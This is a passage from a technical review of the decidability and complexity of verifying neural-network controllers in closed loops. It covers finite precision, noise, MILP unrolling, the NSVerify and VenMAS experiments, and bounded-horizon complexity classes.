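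Overflow can change the answer too. Consider this two-counter machine:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | INC(0) |
| 1 | JZ(0, 3) |
| 2 | JZ(1, 0) |
| 3 | STOP |

With exact numbers, counter 0 is at least 1 whenever the machine reaches line 1, so the machine never stops. If the plant instead stores each number in an 8-bit register that goes from 255 back to 0, the 256th increment sets the counter to 0, and the loop reaches the STOP line after 767 steps. If the register stays at 255, the loop never reaches the STOP line. A description of a finite-precision loop must therefore include its rounding and overflow rules. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) includes both rules in its definition of fixed-point arithmetic.

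Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in two verifiers for single networks. They constructed inputs that proved the verifiers unsound. The verifiers had certified that small changes to an input could not harmfully change a network's output, but some of those changes did so in floating-point arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the problem affects every state-of-the-art verifier they know of. These verifiers bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed code's output can fall outside those bounds. They designed networks to behave differently depending on the order and precision of the arithmetic operations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because they built these networks to mislead, the experiment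 does not show how often ordinary trained networks fail in this way.

The order of operations matters because it can change the result of floating-point addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results in 64-bit arithmetic. According to *TAO* (2025), deployed systems can vary in how they order and combine operations, so the same computation can give different results. A state can then have several possible successors, and a run that returns to an earlier state may continue differently the second time. The search has to follow every successor, but the number of states is still finite, so reachability is still decidable.

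One remedy is to include the arithmetic in the proof. *TorchLean* (2026) describes neural networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with explicit rules for finite precision. One example is log-softmax, which turns a network's outputs into logarithms of probabilities. The straightforward formula can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic, but a rearranged formula that is equal in exact arithmetic stays finite.

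### How hard quantised networks are to verify

Quantised networks save memory and time by computing with few bits per number, often eight or fewer. Rounding turns a ReLU into a step function, so fixing which ReLUs are active no longer reduces the network to a linear program. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying a single pass through a quantized neural network is PSPACE-hard. In their problem, conditions can refer to individual bits of the output, and the number of bits per value is written as an ordinary number. Writing the width this way makes the problem harder because a few characters can specify a very large width. For example, "1,000,000" specifies a million bits per value.

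The proof uses these long values to check logical formulas with "for every" and "there is". One example is the formula "for every a there is a b different from a". The two-bit value 01 lists both cases for a, and the network's input supplies a choice of b for each case. The input 10 differs from 01 in both positions, so the formula is true. A formula with k "for every" variables has 2ᵏ cases, and one bitwise operation on values 2ᵏ bits long checks them all. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

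Alsmann and colleagues argue that many readers have misread this result as showing that quantisation itself makes verification harder. They prove that the problem remains NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and outputs, as they do for the polyhedra in this report. It is also NP-complete with conditions on individual bits if the network's weights are already stored at the given width. If conditions on bits are combined with a width specified separately from the network, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic. For general floating-point arithmetic, it is then PSPACE-hard and lies in NEXPTIME, but its exact class is open.

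In practice, even a single pass through a small quantised network can be difficult to verify. Henzinger and colleagues tested whether small pixel changes could alter how a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters classified handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by at most 1, their method settled all 99 cases. When each pixel could change by at most 4, it settled 54 of 97 cases, and the best earlier method settled one.

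### Noise

Real plants also have noise, and the undecidability proofs work only without it. In the tape proof, each move to the right multiplies R by 10, so an error of one millionth grows to 1 after six moves and the stored symbols are lost.

Suppose noise can move each next state to any point closer than ε to the one the loop computes. A reachability question is robust if arbitrarily small noise does not change its answer. Noise can't make a reachable target unreachable, because a run without noise is also a possible run with noise. A question therefore fails to be robust exactly when the target is unreachable without noise but reachable for every ε > 0.

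The running example includes both robust and non-robust questions. The third question is robust because the next state from any state up to 4 is at most 2.5, so noise below 1.5 cannot push x above 4. The question of whether a run from 4 reaches x ≤ 1 is not robust. The exact run never reaches 1 but gets arbitrarily close to it, so any amount of noise can push it to x ≤ 1.

If a question is robust and the state space is bounded, two searches running side by side can answer it. The first runs the exact loop and halts if it enters the target set. The second tries to prove safety:

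1. Divide the state space into a grid of small cells.
2. Draw an arrow from one cell to another if the loop can go from some point of the first to some point of the second in one step.
3. If no path of arrows leads from a starting cell to a cell that touches the target, halt with "safe".
4. Otherwise, halve the width of the cells and repeat.

Every exact run follows the arrows, so a "safe" verdict is correct. A path of arrows may not correspond to any exact run, because it can enter a cell at one point and leave from another. The jump between those points is at most the cell's diameter, so it counts as noise. If the system cannot reach the target even with some small amount of noise, a fine enough grid will have no path to the target. For a robust question, one of the two searches must therefore halt.

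Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, determines how hard the problem is under these assumptions:

- The state space is a closed box with rational corners. The target is also such a box, and the run starts from a single rational point.
- An algorithm can compute the next state in polynomial time, and one step of the system stretches small distances by at most a bounded factor.
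- The system is polynomially robust, which means that noise of size 2 to the power −q(n) does not change the answer, where q is a polynomial and n measures the length of the numbers in the question.
- The input gives the noise level 2⁻ᵖ with p written in unary, as a string of p marks, so a finer noise level makes the input longer.

Under these assumptions, reachability is PSPACE-complete. Blanc proves this for functions composed of a few operations such as addition, halving and tanh, and notes that the proof also covers piecewise-linear maps.

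Membership in PSPACE comes from earlier work by Blanc and Olivier Bournez, which uses a grid like the one above. The grid has exponentially many cells, but each cell has a short address. To determine whether a path exists, the algorithm tries every cell as the midpoint and checks each half the same way, reusing the same memory for each check.

The hardness proof simulates Turing machines that use at most S tape cells. It encodes the tape in base 4, so any two different configurations of the machine are at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for S = 10. Noise much smaller than this distance cannot turn one configuration into another. With an unlimited tape, configurations can be arbitrarily close together, so no fixed amount of noise is harmless, and the simulation cannot be used to prove undecidability for robust systems.

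One may not know whether a given system is robust, and Blanc assumes robustness without giving a test for it. No algorithm can decide, for every piecewise-linear loop on a bounded state space, whether a reachability question is robust. Suppose such an algorithm existed. If it found a question robust, the two searches would answer it. If it found the question not robust, the answer would have to be "unreachable", because only questions with that answer can fail to be robust. The algorithm would therefore decide reachability for all these loops, which the tape proof rules out.

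The two searches are useful even when we don't know whether the question is robust, because if either halts, its answer is correct in both cases. Someone who only cares about noise above a certain level can also stop refining the grid at that level. The search then either proves the exact loop safe or finds a path to the target that needs only a small amount of noise. For a physical system, such a path is reason enough not to call the system safe. The computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables. For example, dividing three variables into a million intervals each gives 10¹⁸ cells.

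### The number of state variables and the type of plant

Reducing the number of state variables does little to avoid undecidability, because two are already enough, as Moore showed with piecewise-linear maps of the plane. A ReLU network can compute such a map if the coordinates are encoded with digits that leave gaps between the possible values, as in the tape proof.

With one state variable, it is not known whether reachability is decidable for all piecewise-linear maps, even those with only two pieces. These maps can be discontinuous where two pieces meet, whereas a ReLU network computes a continuous function. One-dimensional control loops such as the running example are therefore a special case, and many of them have easy proofs.

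Removing the ReLUs leads to another open question. If the controller and the plant are both linear, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. Consider a loop whose state is a pair of numbers (a, b) and whose next state is (b, 2b − 5a). Starting from (1, 1), the first entry takes these values:

1, 1, −3, −11, −7, 41, 117, 29, −527, ...

The sequence never reaches 0. Its signs follow no obvious pattern and its entries do not simply grow, but 2b is always even and 5a is odd whenever a is odd, so every entry is odd.

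The general version of this question is the Skolem problem, which is to decide whether a sequence ever contains a zero when each term is a fixed linear combination of a fixed number of earlier terms. An algorithm is known when each term depends on at most four earlier ones, but not in general. So for some linear loops with five or more state variables, no known method is guaranteed to decide whether the first entry ever becomes 0. Whether an entry ever becomes negative is also an open problem in general. An algorithm for linear loops may still exist, as Siegelmann and Sontag expected, whereas the undecidability result rules out a general algorithm for ReLU loops.

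Reachability can be undecidable for a nonlinear plant even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1999 result by Pascal Koiran and Cristopher Moore that a map given by a single smooth formula in one or two variables can simulate a universal Turing machine. Reachability is also undecidable for linear hybrid automata, which switch between finitely many modes and whose variables change at a constant rate in each mode. Reachability can therefore remain undecidable for such plants even if a simpler controller replaces the neural network.

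The table shows how the assumptions affect whether reachability over an unbounded horizon is decidable. Each row describes a class of systems, so it may still be possible to prove results about individual systems in a class marked "undecidable" or "open".

| Assumption | Status of the unbounded question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any ReLU controller, exact numbers, plant that copies the action | Undecidable | Schilling and Zimmermann |
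| Piecewise-linear loop, bounded range, unlimited digits | Undecidable | Akintunde and colleagues |
| Controller and plant with bounded range and finite precision | Decidable, PSPACE-complete | Finite-state argument above |
| Robust question on a bounded state space | Decidable | Blanc |
| Polynomially robust system, with Blanc's other assumptions | PSPACE-complete | Blanc |
| Piecewise-linear map, two state variables | Undecidable | Moore |
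| Piecewise-linear map, one state variable | Open | Long-standing open problem |
| Linear loop, target "one entry is 0" | Decidable up to four state variables, open in general | Skolem problem |
| Smooth nonlinear plant with one or two variables, no controller | Undecidable | Koiran and Moore, cited by Schilling and Zimmermann |

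## Solving the question exactly for a fixed number of steps

If the number of steps k is fixed, the controller is a ReLU network and the plant is piecewise linear, the reachability question can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a finite list of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Fast commercial solvers exist for MILPs. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, those values describe a run from the initial set into the target set. If it proves that no such values exist, no starting state leads into the target set at step k.

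### Copying the loop k times

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues set out the procedure for closed loops:

1. Write linear constraints that hold exactly when u is the controller's action in state x.
2. Write linear constraints that hold exactly when the plant goes from x to x′ under the action u.
3. Make k copies of both sets of constraints, with new variables in each copy.
4. Set the next state in each copy equal to the current state in the copy after it.
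5. Require the first state to lie in the initial set and the last state to lie in the target set.
6. Ask a solver whether all the constraints can hold at once.

This is usually called unrolling. One such program checks whether the system can be in the target at exactly step k, so checking whether it can reach the target within k steps means solving one program for each number of steps from 0 to k, stopping at the first "yes".

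A linear plant adds only equations to the program. A plant with several cases also needs variables that are 0 or 1. For example, the cart from the first section stops at position 10 if its next position p′ would be beyond the end of the track. This rule has the form "if h is negative, then g is at most 0", with h = 10 − p′. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, encode such rules with a binary variable δ and a large constant M:

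h ≥ −Mδ

g ≤ M(1 − δ)

If h is negative, the first constraint forces δ to be 1, and the second then becomes g ≤ 0. If δ is 0, the second constraint becomes g ≤ M, which has no effect if M is large enough. Using the rule twice, with g = position − 10 and with g = 10 − position, forces the position to be exactly 10.

### One binary variable per ReLU

A ReLU also has two cases. Let z be its input and r its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Akintunde and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, use four constraints and one binary variable δ:

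r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·δ

r ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints give r = z, and the first ensures z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third give r = 0, and the second ensures z ≤ 0. These are exactly the active and inactive cases of the ReLU. This method is called the big-M encoding because l and u serve as the large constant M.

A controller with n ReLUs needs n binary variables per step, or nk over k steps. Once these variables are fixed, the problem is an ordinary linear program.

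### The running example as a program

The controller in the running example has one ReLU, so each step needs one binary variable. The state stays between 0 and 4, so the ReLU's input x − 1 stays between −1 and 3. For step j, the constraints are:

rⱼ ≥ 0

rⱼ ≥ xⱼ − 1

rⱼ ≤ 3δⱼ

rⱼ ≤ xⱼ − δⱼ

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − 0.5rⱼ

To check whether x can be 1.5 or more at step 2, we write these constraints for j = 0 and j = 1 and add 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≥ 1.5. The table shows how large x₂ can be for each of the four combinations of the two binary variables when the constraint x₂ ≥ 1.5 is left out.

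| δ₀ | δ₁ | Possible starts | x₂ | Largest x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | x₀ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | only 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.25x₀ + 0.75 | 1.75 |

Only the last combination reaches 1.5, and it does so for every start from 3 to 4. The solver therefore returns "yes" and a run such as 4, 2.5, 1.75.

For step 3, we add a third copy. If the ReLU is active at every step, x₃ = 0.125x₀ + 0.875, which is at most 1.375 for x₀ in [0, 4]. In the other seven combinations, x₃ is at most 1. The program has no solution, so x cannot be 1.5 or more at step 3 from any of these starts.

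### Why tight bounds matter

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of binary variables, which would take far too long for a real network. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the program into a linear program that it can solve quickly. Every solution of the original program is also a solution of this relaxed program, so if the relaxed program has no solution, the original has none either. If the relaxed solution sets some binary variable to a fraction, the solver fixes that variable to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, then repeats the process on each branch.

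In the running example, the relaxed program for x₃ ≥ 1.5 already has no solution, so the solver doesn't have to branch. How often it has to branch depends heavily on l and u. For example, x cannot be below 0 at step 1, and with l = −1 and u = 3 the relaxed program is enough to show it. The constants l = −100 and u = 100 are also valid, since the ReLU's input lies between them, but the relaxed program then has a solution with x₀ = 0, δ₀ = 0.495 and r₀ = 49.5, which makes x₁ equal to −24.75. The solver has to try δ₀ = 0 and δ₀ = 1 separately to rule out a negative x₁. That takes almost no time with one ReLU, but an unrolled program can have thousands of binary variables.

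Good bounds can also remove binary variables. If the running example started between 2 and 4, the ReLU's input would be positive at every step, so we could replace r with x − 1 and would need no binary variables. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) automate this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* by computing a range for every neuron at every step and simplifying each ReLU whose input cannot change sign.

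They illustrate it with a small network that has a memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step it receives two inputs a and b between 0 and 1 and updates m as follows:

new m = ReLU(ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b) + m)

The question is whether m is at most 2 after three steps. The variables' ranges alone imply only that m grows by at most 1 per step, which gives an upper bound of 3 and doesn't settle the question. But a + b is never negative, so ReLU(a + b) is equal to a + b. ReLU(b − a) is never larger than a + b, so m stays at 0.

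Bounds that are too narrow are worse than loose ones because they make the verifier unsound. Setting u to 1 in the running example would exclude every start above 2. The solver would then report that x cannot be 1.5 at step 2, although the run from 4 is at 1.75.

### NSVerify and the pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues built the 2018 procedure into a tool called NSVerify, which passes its programs to the commercial solver Gurobi. They tested it on a pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard control tasks. The pendulum's state is its angle θ from upright, in radians, and its angular velocity ω. Twenty times a second, a network chooses a torque a, which the plant limits to between −2 and 2. With the constants filled in, the plant's equations are:

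new ω = ω + 0.75 sin θ + 0.15a

new θ = θ + 0.05 · (new ω)

The sine function is not piecewise linear, so the plant used ReLU networks trained to imitate the sine and cosine. The program for one step had 1,214 constraints and 975 variables, 246 of them binary.

One experiment considered a pendulum leaning to the left and falling further left at a speed between 0.10 and 0.18. Could its speed reach 0.20 one step later? NSVerify found a run in which it does. The network should have pushed the pendulum back to the right, but it applied a torque of −0.018, a slight push to the left. For the mirror-image question on the right, NSVerify proved that the speed cannot reach 0.20. The controller therefore handles the two sides differently, and Akintunde and colleagues suggest that biased training data or the training algorithm may be the cause. Each check took about 50 milliseconds. (The run starts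 at an angle of −0.049, outside the stated range of −π/8 to −π/16, so the paper probably has a misprint in one of them.)

In a longer experiment, the pendulum started upright or leaning up to π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3. The experiment tested whether the angle could still be at least ε after a given number of steps, for four values of ε between π/500 and π/70.

| Steps | Constraints (approx.) | Binary variables (approx.) | Solver time |
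|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,214 | 246 | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 4,856 | 984 | 1.5 to 2.2 s |
| 6 | 7,284 | 1,476 | 17 to 20 s |
| 8 | 9,712 | 1,968 | 77 to 150 s |

Increasing the horizon from one step to eight makes the program eight times larger and the solving time more than a thousand times longer. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of the pendulum's motion.

### VenMAS on a frozen lake

A later tool, VenMAS, handles plants in which an action can have several outcomes. In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues tested two ways of encoding the choice between outcomes. The single-program method adds binary variables that select an outcome at each step. The split method writes a separate program for each sequence of outcomes, so the programs can run in parallel.

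The first test was FrozenLake, a game on a 3 × 3 grid of ice with tiles numbered from 1 to 9, row by row. The agent starts on tile 1 and tries to reach tile 9 without falling into the holes on tiles 3 and 7. The ice is slippery, so a move can go in the chosen direction or in either direction at right angles to it. The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. VenMAS proved that the controller avoids the holes for at least ten steps, but also found that the controller cannot guarantee reaching the goal in a given number of steps.

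The times for proving that the agent avoids the holes were as follows, with a limit of one hour:

| Steps | Single program | Split, one program at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s |
| 6 | 241 s | 1.2 s |
| 8 | 3,476 s | 10 s |
| 9 | Over 1 hour | 33 s |
| 10 | Over 1 hour | 111 s |

Loose bounds explain most of the difference. The state is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the agent's tile and 0 for the others. If the agent on tile 5 tries to move down, it lands on tile 8, 4 or 6. The single-program method bounds each number separately, so each of those three entries can be anything from 0 to 1. These bounds also allow the agent to be on all three tiles at once, or on none, and they become looser when they pass through the network again.

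In the split method, each program follows one path from a known start, so every state is known exactly. The bounds alone then ruled out every path into a hole, so the tool had no programs left to send to the solver. But the number of paths triples with every step, and the running time roughly triples too.

In FrozenLake, the agent can only be on nine tiles, so running the network once per tile and listing the possible moves would answer the question for any number of steps, without either method. The test is useful mainly for comparing the encodings.

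### VenMAS on aircraft advisories

The other test was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or hold. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The plant's state contains the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft, the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory.

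At the start, the pilot is descending towards the other aircraft, which is 129 to 133 feet below, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. VenMAS checked whether the vertical gap could be 100 feet or less after k seconds. Even after ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so a gap this small is not yet a near collision.

With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the gap stayed above 100 feet at every step. With a descent of 22.5 feet per second, VenMAS found a violation at step 3, which can be checked by hand. The gap starts at 129 feet, the system advises a climb every second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8.05 feet per second squared. The gap is then 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet after one, two and three seconds. If the pilot keeps accelerating at this rate, the gap is back to 103.4 feet a second later.

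For ten steps, the times depended strongly on the initial descent rate:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Single program | Split, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 to 37.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 s | 171 to 181 s |
| 39 | 68 s | 563 s |
| 40 | 1,761 s | 2,167 s |
| 43.5 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |

Here the single-program method was usually faster, because the bounds stayed tight even after ten steps, partly because each check covered only one descent rate and a four-foot range of altitudes. Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the slow cases are near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. Uncertainty about the pilot's acceleration loosens the bounds there, so the solver has to branch more often.

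These times were measured on desktop computers and solver versions from 2018 and 2021, so they do not show how long the same checks would take today.

### When the program differs from the plant

The solver's answer is exact only for the program it receives. In the pendulum experiments, that program contained networks that approximated the sine and cosine. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, but one still has to measure a particular trained network's error. Akintunde and colleagues suggest measures such as the average error over a sample of inputs, which does not bound the largest error. They also note that the approximation matters more as the number of steps grows.

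The runs printed in their paper seem to show this error. For example, one step starts at angle 0.049 and velocity 0.115 with a torque of −1.54. The pendulum's equations give a new velocity of −0.079, but the printed value is −0.075. The other two printed steps are off by a similar amount in the same direction, and rounding in the printed numbers is too small to explain the differences. The most likely cause is the networks that replaced the sine and cosine.

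An error of 0.0045 in velocity at every step would, if nothing corrected it, add up to about 0.008 radians in the angle after eight steps, which is more than π/500, the smallest angle tested. This is only a rough estimate, because the controller's reactions could reduce or increase the error. Still, a proof that the imitation pendulum stays below such a small angle does not carry over to the real equations without a bound on the approximation error.

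The VerticalCAS plant also simplifies the pilot's behavior. For example, a pilot told not to descend may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but the program allows only the two endpoints and the midpoint. A "safe" verdict therefore covers only those three accelerations at each step.

### Rounding inside the solver

MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of the constraints. Akintunde and colleagues used Gurobi's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the VenMAS experiments. In the running example started at 4, the exact state never reaches x ≤ 1, but after 22 steps it is only about 7 × 10⁻⁷ above 1, so a solver with this tolerance can report that x ≤ 1 is reachable.

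Running the system from the initial state that the solver returns exposes a false alarm of this kind, if the arithmetic is exact or precise enough. For NSVerify, this replay should also use the original pendulum equations, to check the approximation of the plant. Rounding can also produce a false "safe" verdict, which is harder to notice because there is no run to replay. Akintunde and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such errors were possible in theory but had not appeared in their experiments.

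### Later programs

Controllers with memory make unrolling take more computation. An earlier method copied the controller's past computations to turn it into a network without memory, which became very large as the number of steps grew. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) instead defines the memory at each step from the previous step's variables, which needs fewer variables. Hosseini and colleagues extended this encoding in 2025 to several controllers acting in the same environment. According to their paper, the encoding and the simplification of ReLUs described above together made fixed-step checks up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

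For nonlinear plants, newer tools replace the trained approximation with guaranteed bounds. OVERTVerify and OvertPoly enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds, and encode the ReLU controller exactly. A "safe" verdict therefore also holds for the original discrete-time plant, but a "reachable" verdict may be a false alarm, because the bounds also allow states that the plant cannot produce.

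In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues timed both tools on a set of 12 standard problems. On a cruise-control problem with 50 steps, OvertPoly took 12 seconds and OVERTVerify took 111 seconds. On a 50-step problem with a unicycle, whose motion depends on its speed multiplied by the sine and cosine of its heading, OvertPoly took about 66 minutes and OVERTVerify about four and a half hours. The tools could handle only four of the 12 problems, mostly because the controllers in the rest used activation functions other than ReLU.

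## Estimating the worst-case cost of a bounded check

The solving times in the previous section ranged from a fraction of a second to more than an hour. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed for a bounded check can grow in the worst case. The growth depends mainly on how large k is compared with the length of the question, and on whether the question mixes "for all" with "there exists".

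### One starting state or many

If the loop is deterministic and has a single rational starting state, an algorithm can run it for k steps and check the result. The numbers stay manageable because each piecewise-linear step adds only a limited number of digits. In the running example, the state after k steps from 4 is 1 + 3/2ᵏ, which needs k binary digits after the point. If the plant squared its state, the number of digits could double at every step. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) note in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that this version is P-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time and is as hard as any other problem that can.

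When the check covers a set of starting states, an algorithm has to search for one that leads into the target. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete for a ReLU controller and a piecewise-linear plant. Deciding whether the controller can output a given action at step k is also NP-complete.

Hardness already holds for a horizon of one step. If the controller is the 3-SAT network from the first section and the plant copies the network's output into the state, the loop can reach the target in one step exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

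To prove membership in NP, the 2018 paper used the starting state as the certificate. This leaves the same gap as the proof by Katz and colleagues, because a starting state can have infinitely many digits. In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues filled the gap with the standard fact that a MILP with a solution has one of polynomial length. In the running example, every starting state from 3 to 4 is at 1.5 or more after two steps. That range includes π, which has infinitely many digits, but it also includes 3, which is short enough to use as a certificate.

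### Two state variables are enough

The 3-SAT network needs an input for every logical variable, so that reduction applies only when the number of state variables is not fixed. Bazille and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two state variables, as long as k can grow.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One state variable stores the position in the list and the sum so far. The other, b, stores the choices as digits in base 5, where 4 means "take this number" and 1 means "skip it". Suppose the list is 3, 5, 6 and the total is 9. After a set-up step, the run for the choice "take, skip, take" looks like this, with an extra 1 at the end of b as a marker:

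| Number | Digit | Sum afterwards | b afterwards (base 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.4141 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.0141 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.0041 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 0.0001 |

The initial set allows every b from 0 to 1, so choosing a starting state amounts to choosing a subset. But most values of b also contain the digits 0, 2 or 3, which stand for no choice. The map can't simply send those points elsewhere, because it has to be continuous. Bazille and colleagues therefore give these digits harmless meanings:

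- A 0 or a 3 clears all later digits, and the run never reaches the target.
- A 2 adds nothing to the sum and replaces every later digit d with 4 − d.

Any run that reaches the target therefore still sums an actual subset of the list. A ReLU network of polynomial size can compute this map, so the result also holds for neural controllers when the plant copies the action.

### Environments with several possible outcomes

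In the frozen lake example from the previous section, each move has three possible outcomes, so ten moves can unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. This branching does not change the complexity class of a safety check, because one starting state and one list of ten outcomes that ends in a hole are enough to prove the system unsafe. Akintunde and colleagues conclude in their 2021 paper that bounded safety is coNP-complete with or without branching.

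Deciding whether every run reaches a goal within k steps is also coNP-complete, as Bazille and colleagues show for deterministic piecewise-linear maps. The certificate for a "no" answer is a run that stays outside the goal for all k steps.

### Long horizons with short descriptions

These results assume that k is written in unary, as a string of k marks. Bazille and colleagues state this assumption, but the 2018 paper by Akintunde and colleagues does not mention it. The assumption matters because the unrolled program contains k copies of the loop. If k is written in binary, each additional bit can double the length of the program.

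For example, the pendulum controller of the previous section acts 20 times a second, so ten hours of operation are 720,000 steps. Writing that number takes only six digits, but the unrolled program would have about 177 million binary variables.

A small counter shows how long a run can be compared with its description. The state consists of n bits, b₁ to bₙ, starting at 0, and each step adds 1 to the binary number they form:

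cᵢ = ReLU(b₁ + … + bᵢ₋₁ − (i − 2))

new bᵢ = bᵢ + cᵢ − 2cᵢ₊₁

Here cᵢ is the carry into bit i, which is 1 only if all lower bits are 1. With n = 64, the network needs 64 ReLUs, and the loop reaches the all-ones state after 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The question of whether it reaches that state within 2⁶⁴ steps can be written in one line, but the unrolled program would have more than 10²¹ ReLUs.

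The counter's behavior is easy to see, but the state variables can also hold the tape of a Turing machine, as in the section on finite precision. A machine with q internal states, S tape cells and three symbols has at most k = q · S · 3ˢ configurations, so if it accepts its input, it does so within k steps. The number of bits needed to write k is roughly proportional to S. Checking whether the loop reaches an accepting state within k steps therefore decides whether the machine accepts. This makes the bounded problem with k in binary PSPACE-hard, even from a single starting state.

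The problem is also in NEXPTIME, because an algorithm can write out the whole unrolled program, guess which ReLUs are active at each step, and solve the resulting linear program, all in exponential time.

The difference between unary and binary may also explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. In slides from 2023, five years after the NP-completeness result, Schilling listed the complexity of ReLU control systems with a bounded number of steps as an open question. The slides do not specify how the input encodes the number of steps. The NP-completeness result answers the question if the number is in unary, but does not apply if it is in binary.

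Bazille and colleagues wrote that they did not know the complexity for binary time, and nobody seems to have published a tight bound since. However, the tape proof from the second section suggests one. It carries out one Turing step per loop step and stores the tape in digits, so 2ᵐ steps of the loop can simulate 2ᵐ steps of a machine with a tape up to 2ᵐ cells long. Two more state variables let the starting state supply a certificate:

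1. A variable G starts anywhere between 0 and 1. At each step the loop removes its first decimal digit and passes it to the machine as the next symbol of the certificate.
2. A variable e starts at 0. It increases whenever 10G lies outside the ranges 0 to 0.2 and 1 to 1.2, which hold the valid digits 0 and 1, and it never decreases. The target requires e to be 0.

The loop can then reach the target within 2ᵐ steps if and only if some certificate makes the machine accept in that time. If this sketch is right, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete when k is written in binary.

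The sketch relies on numbers with exponentially many digits. Bazille and colleagues also consider loops that round every state down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is written in unary. Reachability is then PSPACE-complete for two or more state variables, even with no limit on the number of steps.

### Mixing "for all" and "there exists"

Some questions about branching environments need both universal and existential quantifiers, such as "whatever happens at the first step, can the agent still reach the goal at the second?" Akintunde and colleagues express such questions in bounded CTL, a version of computation tree logic in which every statement covers a fixed number of steps. Its two basic operators mean "on every path, after k steps" and "on some path, after k steps", and a formula can nest them.

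A single path no longer works as a certificate. If "there exists" follows "for all", the certificate needs a separate choice for each outcome that "for all" covers, and repeated alternation can make the number of choices grow exponentially.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard by translating quantified Boolean formulas into control loops. A small example is "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". It is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. The loop evaluates the formula as follows:

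1. The state has an entry for x, an entry for y and an entry for a count. All three start at −1, which means "not set".
2. The network finds the first variable that is not set, and its action tells the environment which one it is.
3. The environment sets that variable to 0 or 1. Both outcomes are possible, so the run branches.
4. Once both variables have values, the network counts how many clauses are true, and the environment stores the count.

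| x | y | True clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bounded CTL question is then whether, for every outcome of the first step, some outcome of the second makes the stored count 2. The table gives a suitable y for each x, so the answer is yes. Longer formulas work the same way, with one branching step per variable.

The upper bound in the same paper is coNEXPTIME, which is NEXPTIME with the yes and no answers swapped. The procedure checks a property by searching for a starting state that satisfies its negation. Each "for all" in the negated property requires a copy of the rest of the program for every outcome, so with k steps and b outcomes per step, the program can grow in proportion to k · bᵏ. For ten steps and three outcomes, this factor is 590,490. If the negated property contains only "there exists", as it does for safety, the factor is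 k · b, or 30.

The exact complexity class lies between these two bounds. If there is only one rational starting state and k is in unary, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because an algorithm can explore the branches one at a time, storing only the current path, and the hardness proof still applies because it uses a single starting state.

### Decision-tree controllers

The decision trees from the second section compare one variable at a time with a constant, and each leaf holds one fixed action. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that bounded verification of such controllers is PSPACE-complete. The property being verified is that every run reaches a goal within a given number of steps without first entering an error set.

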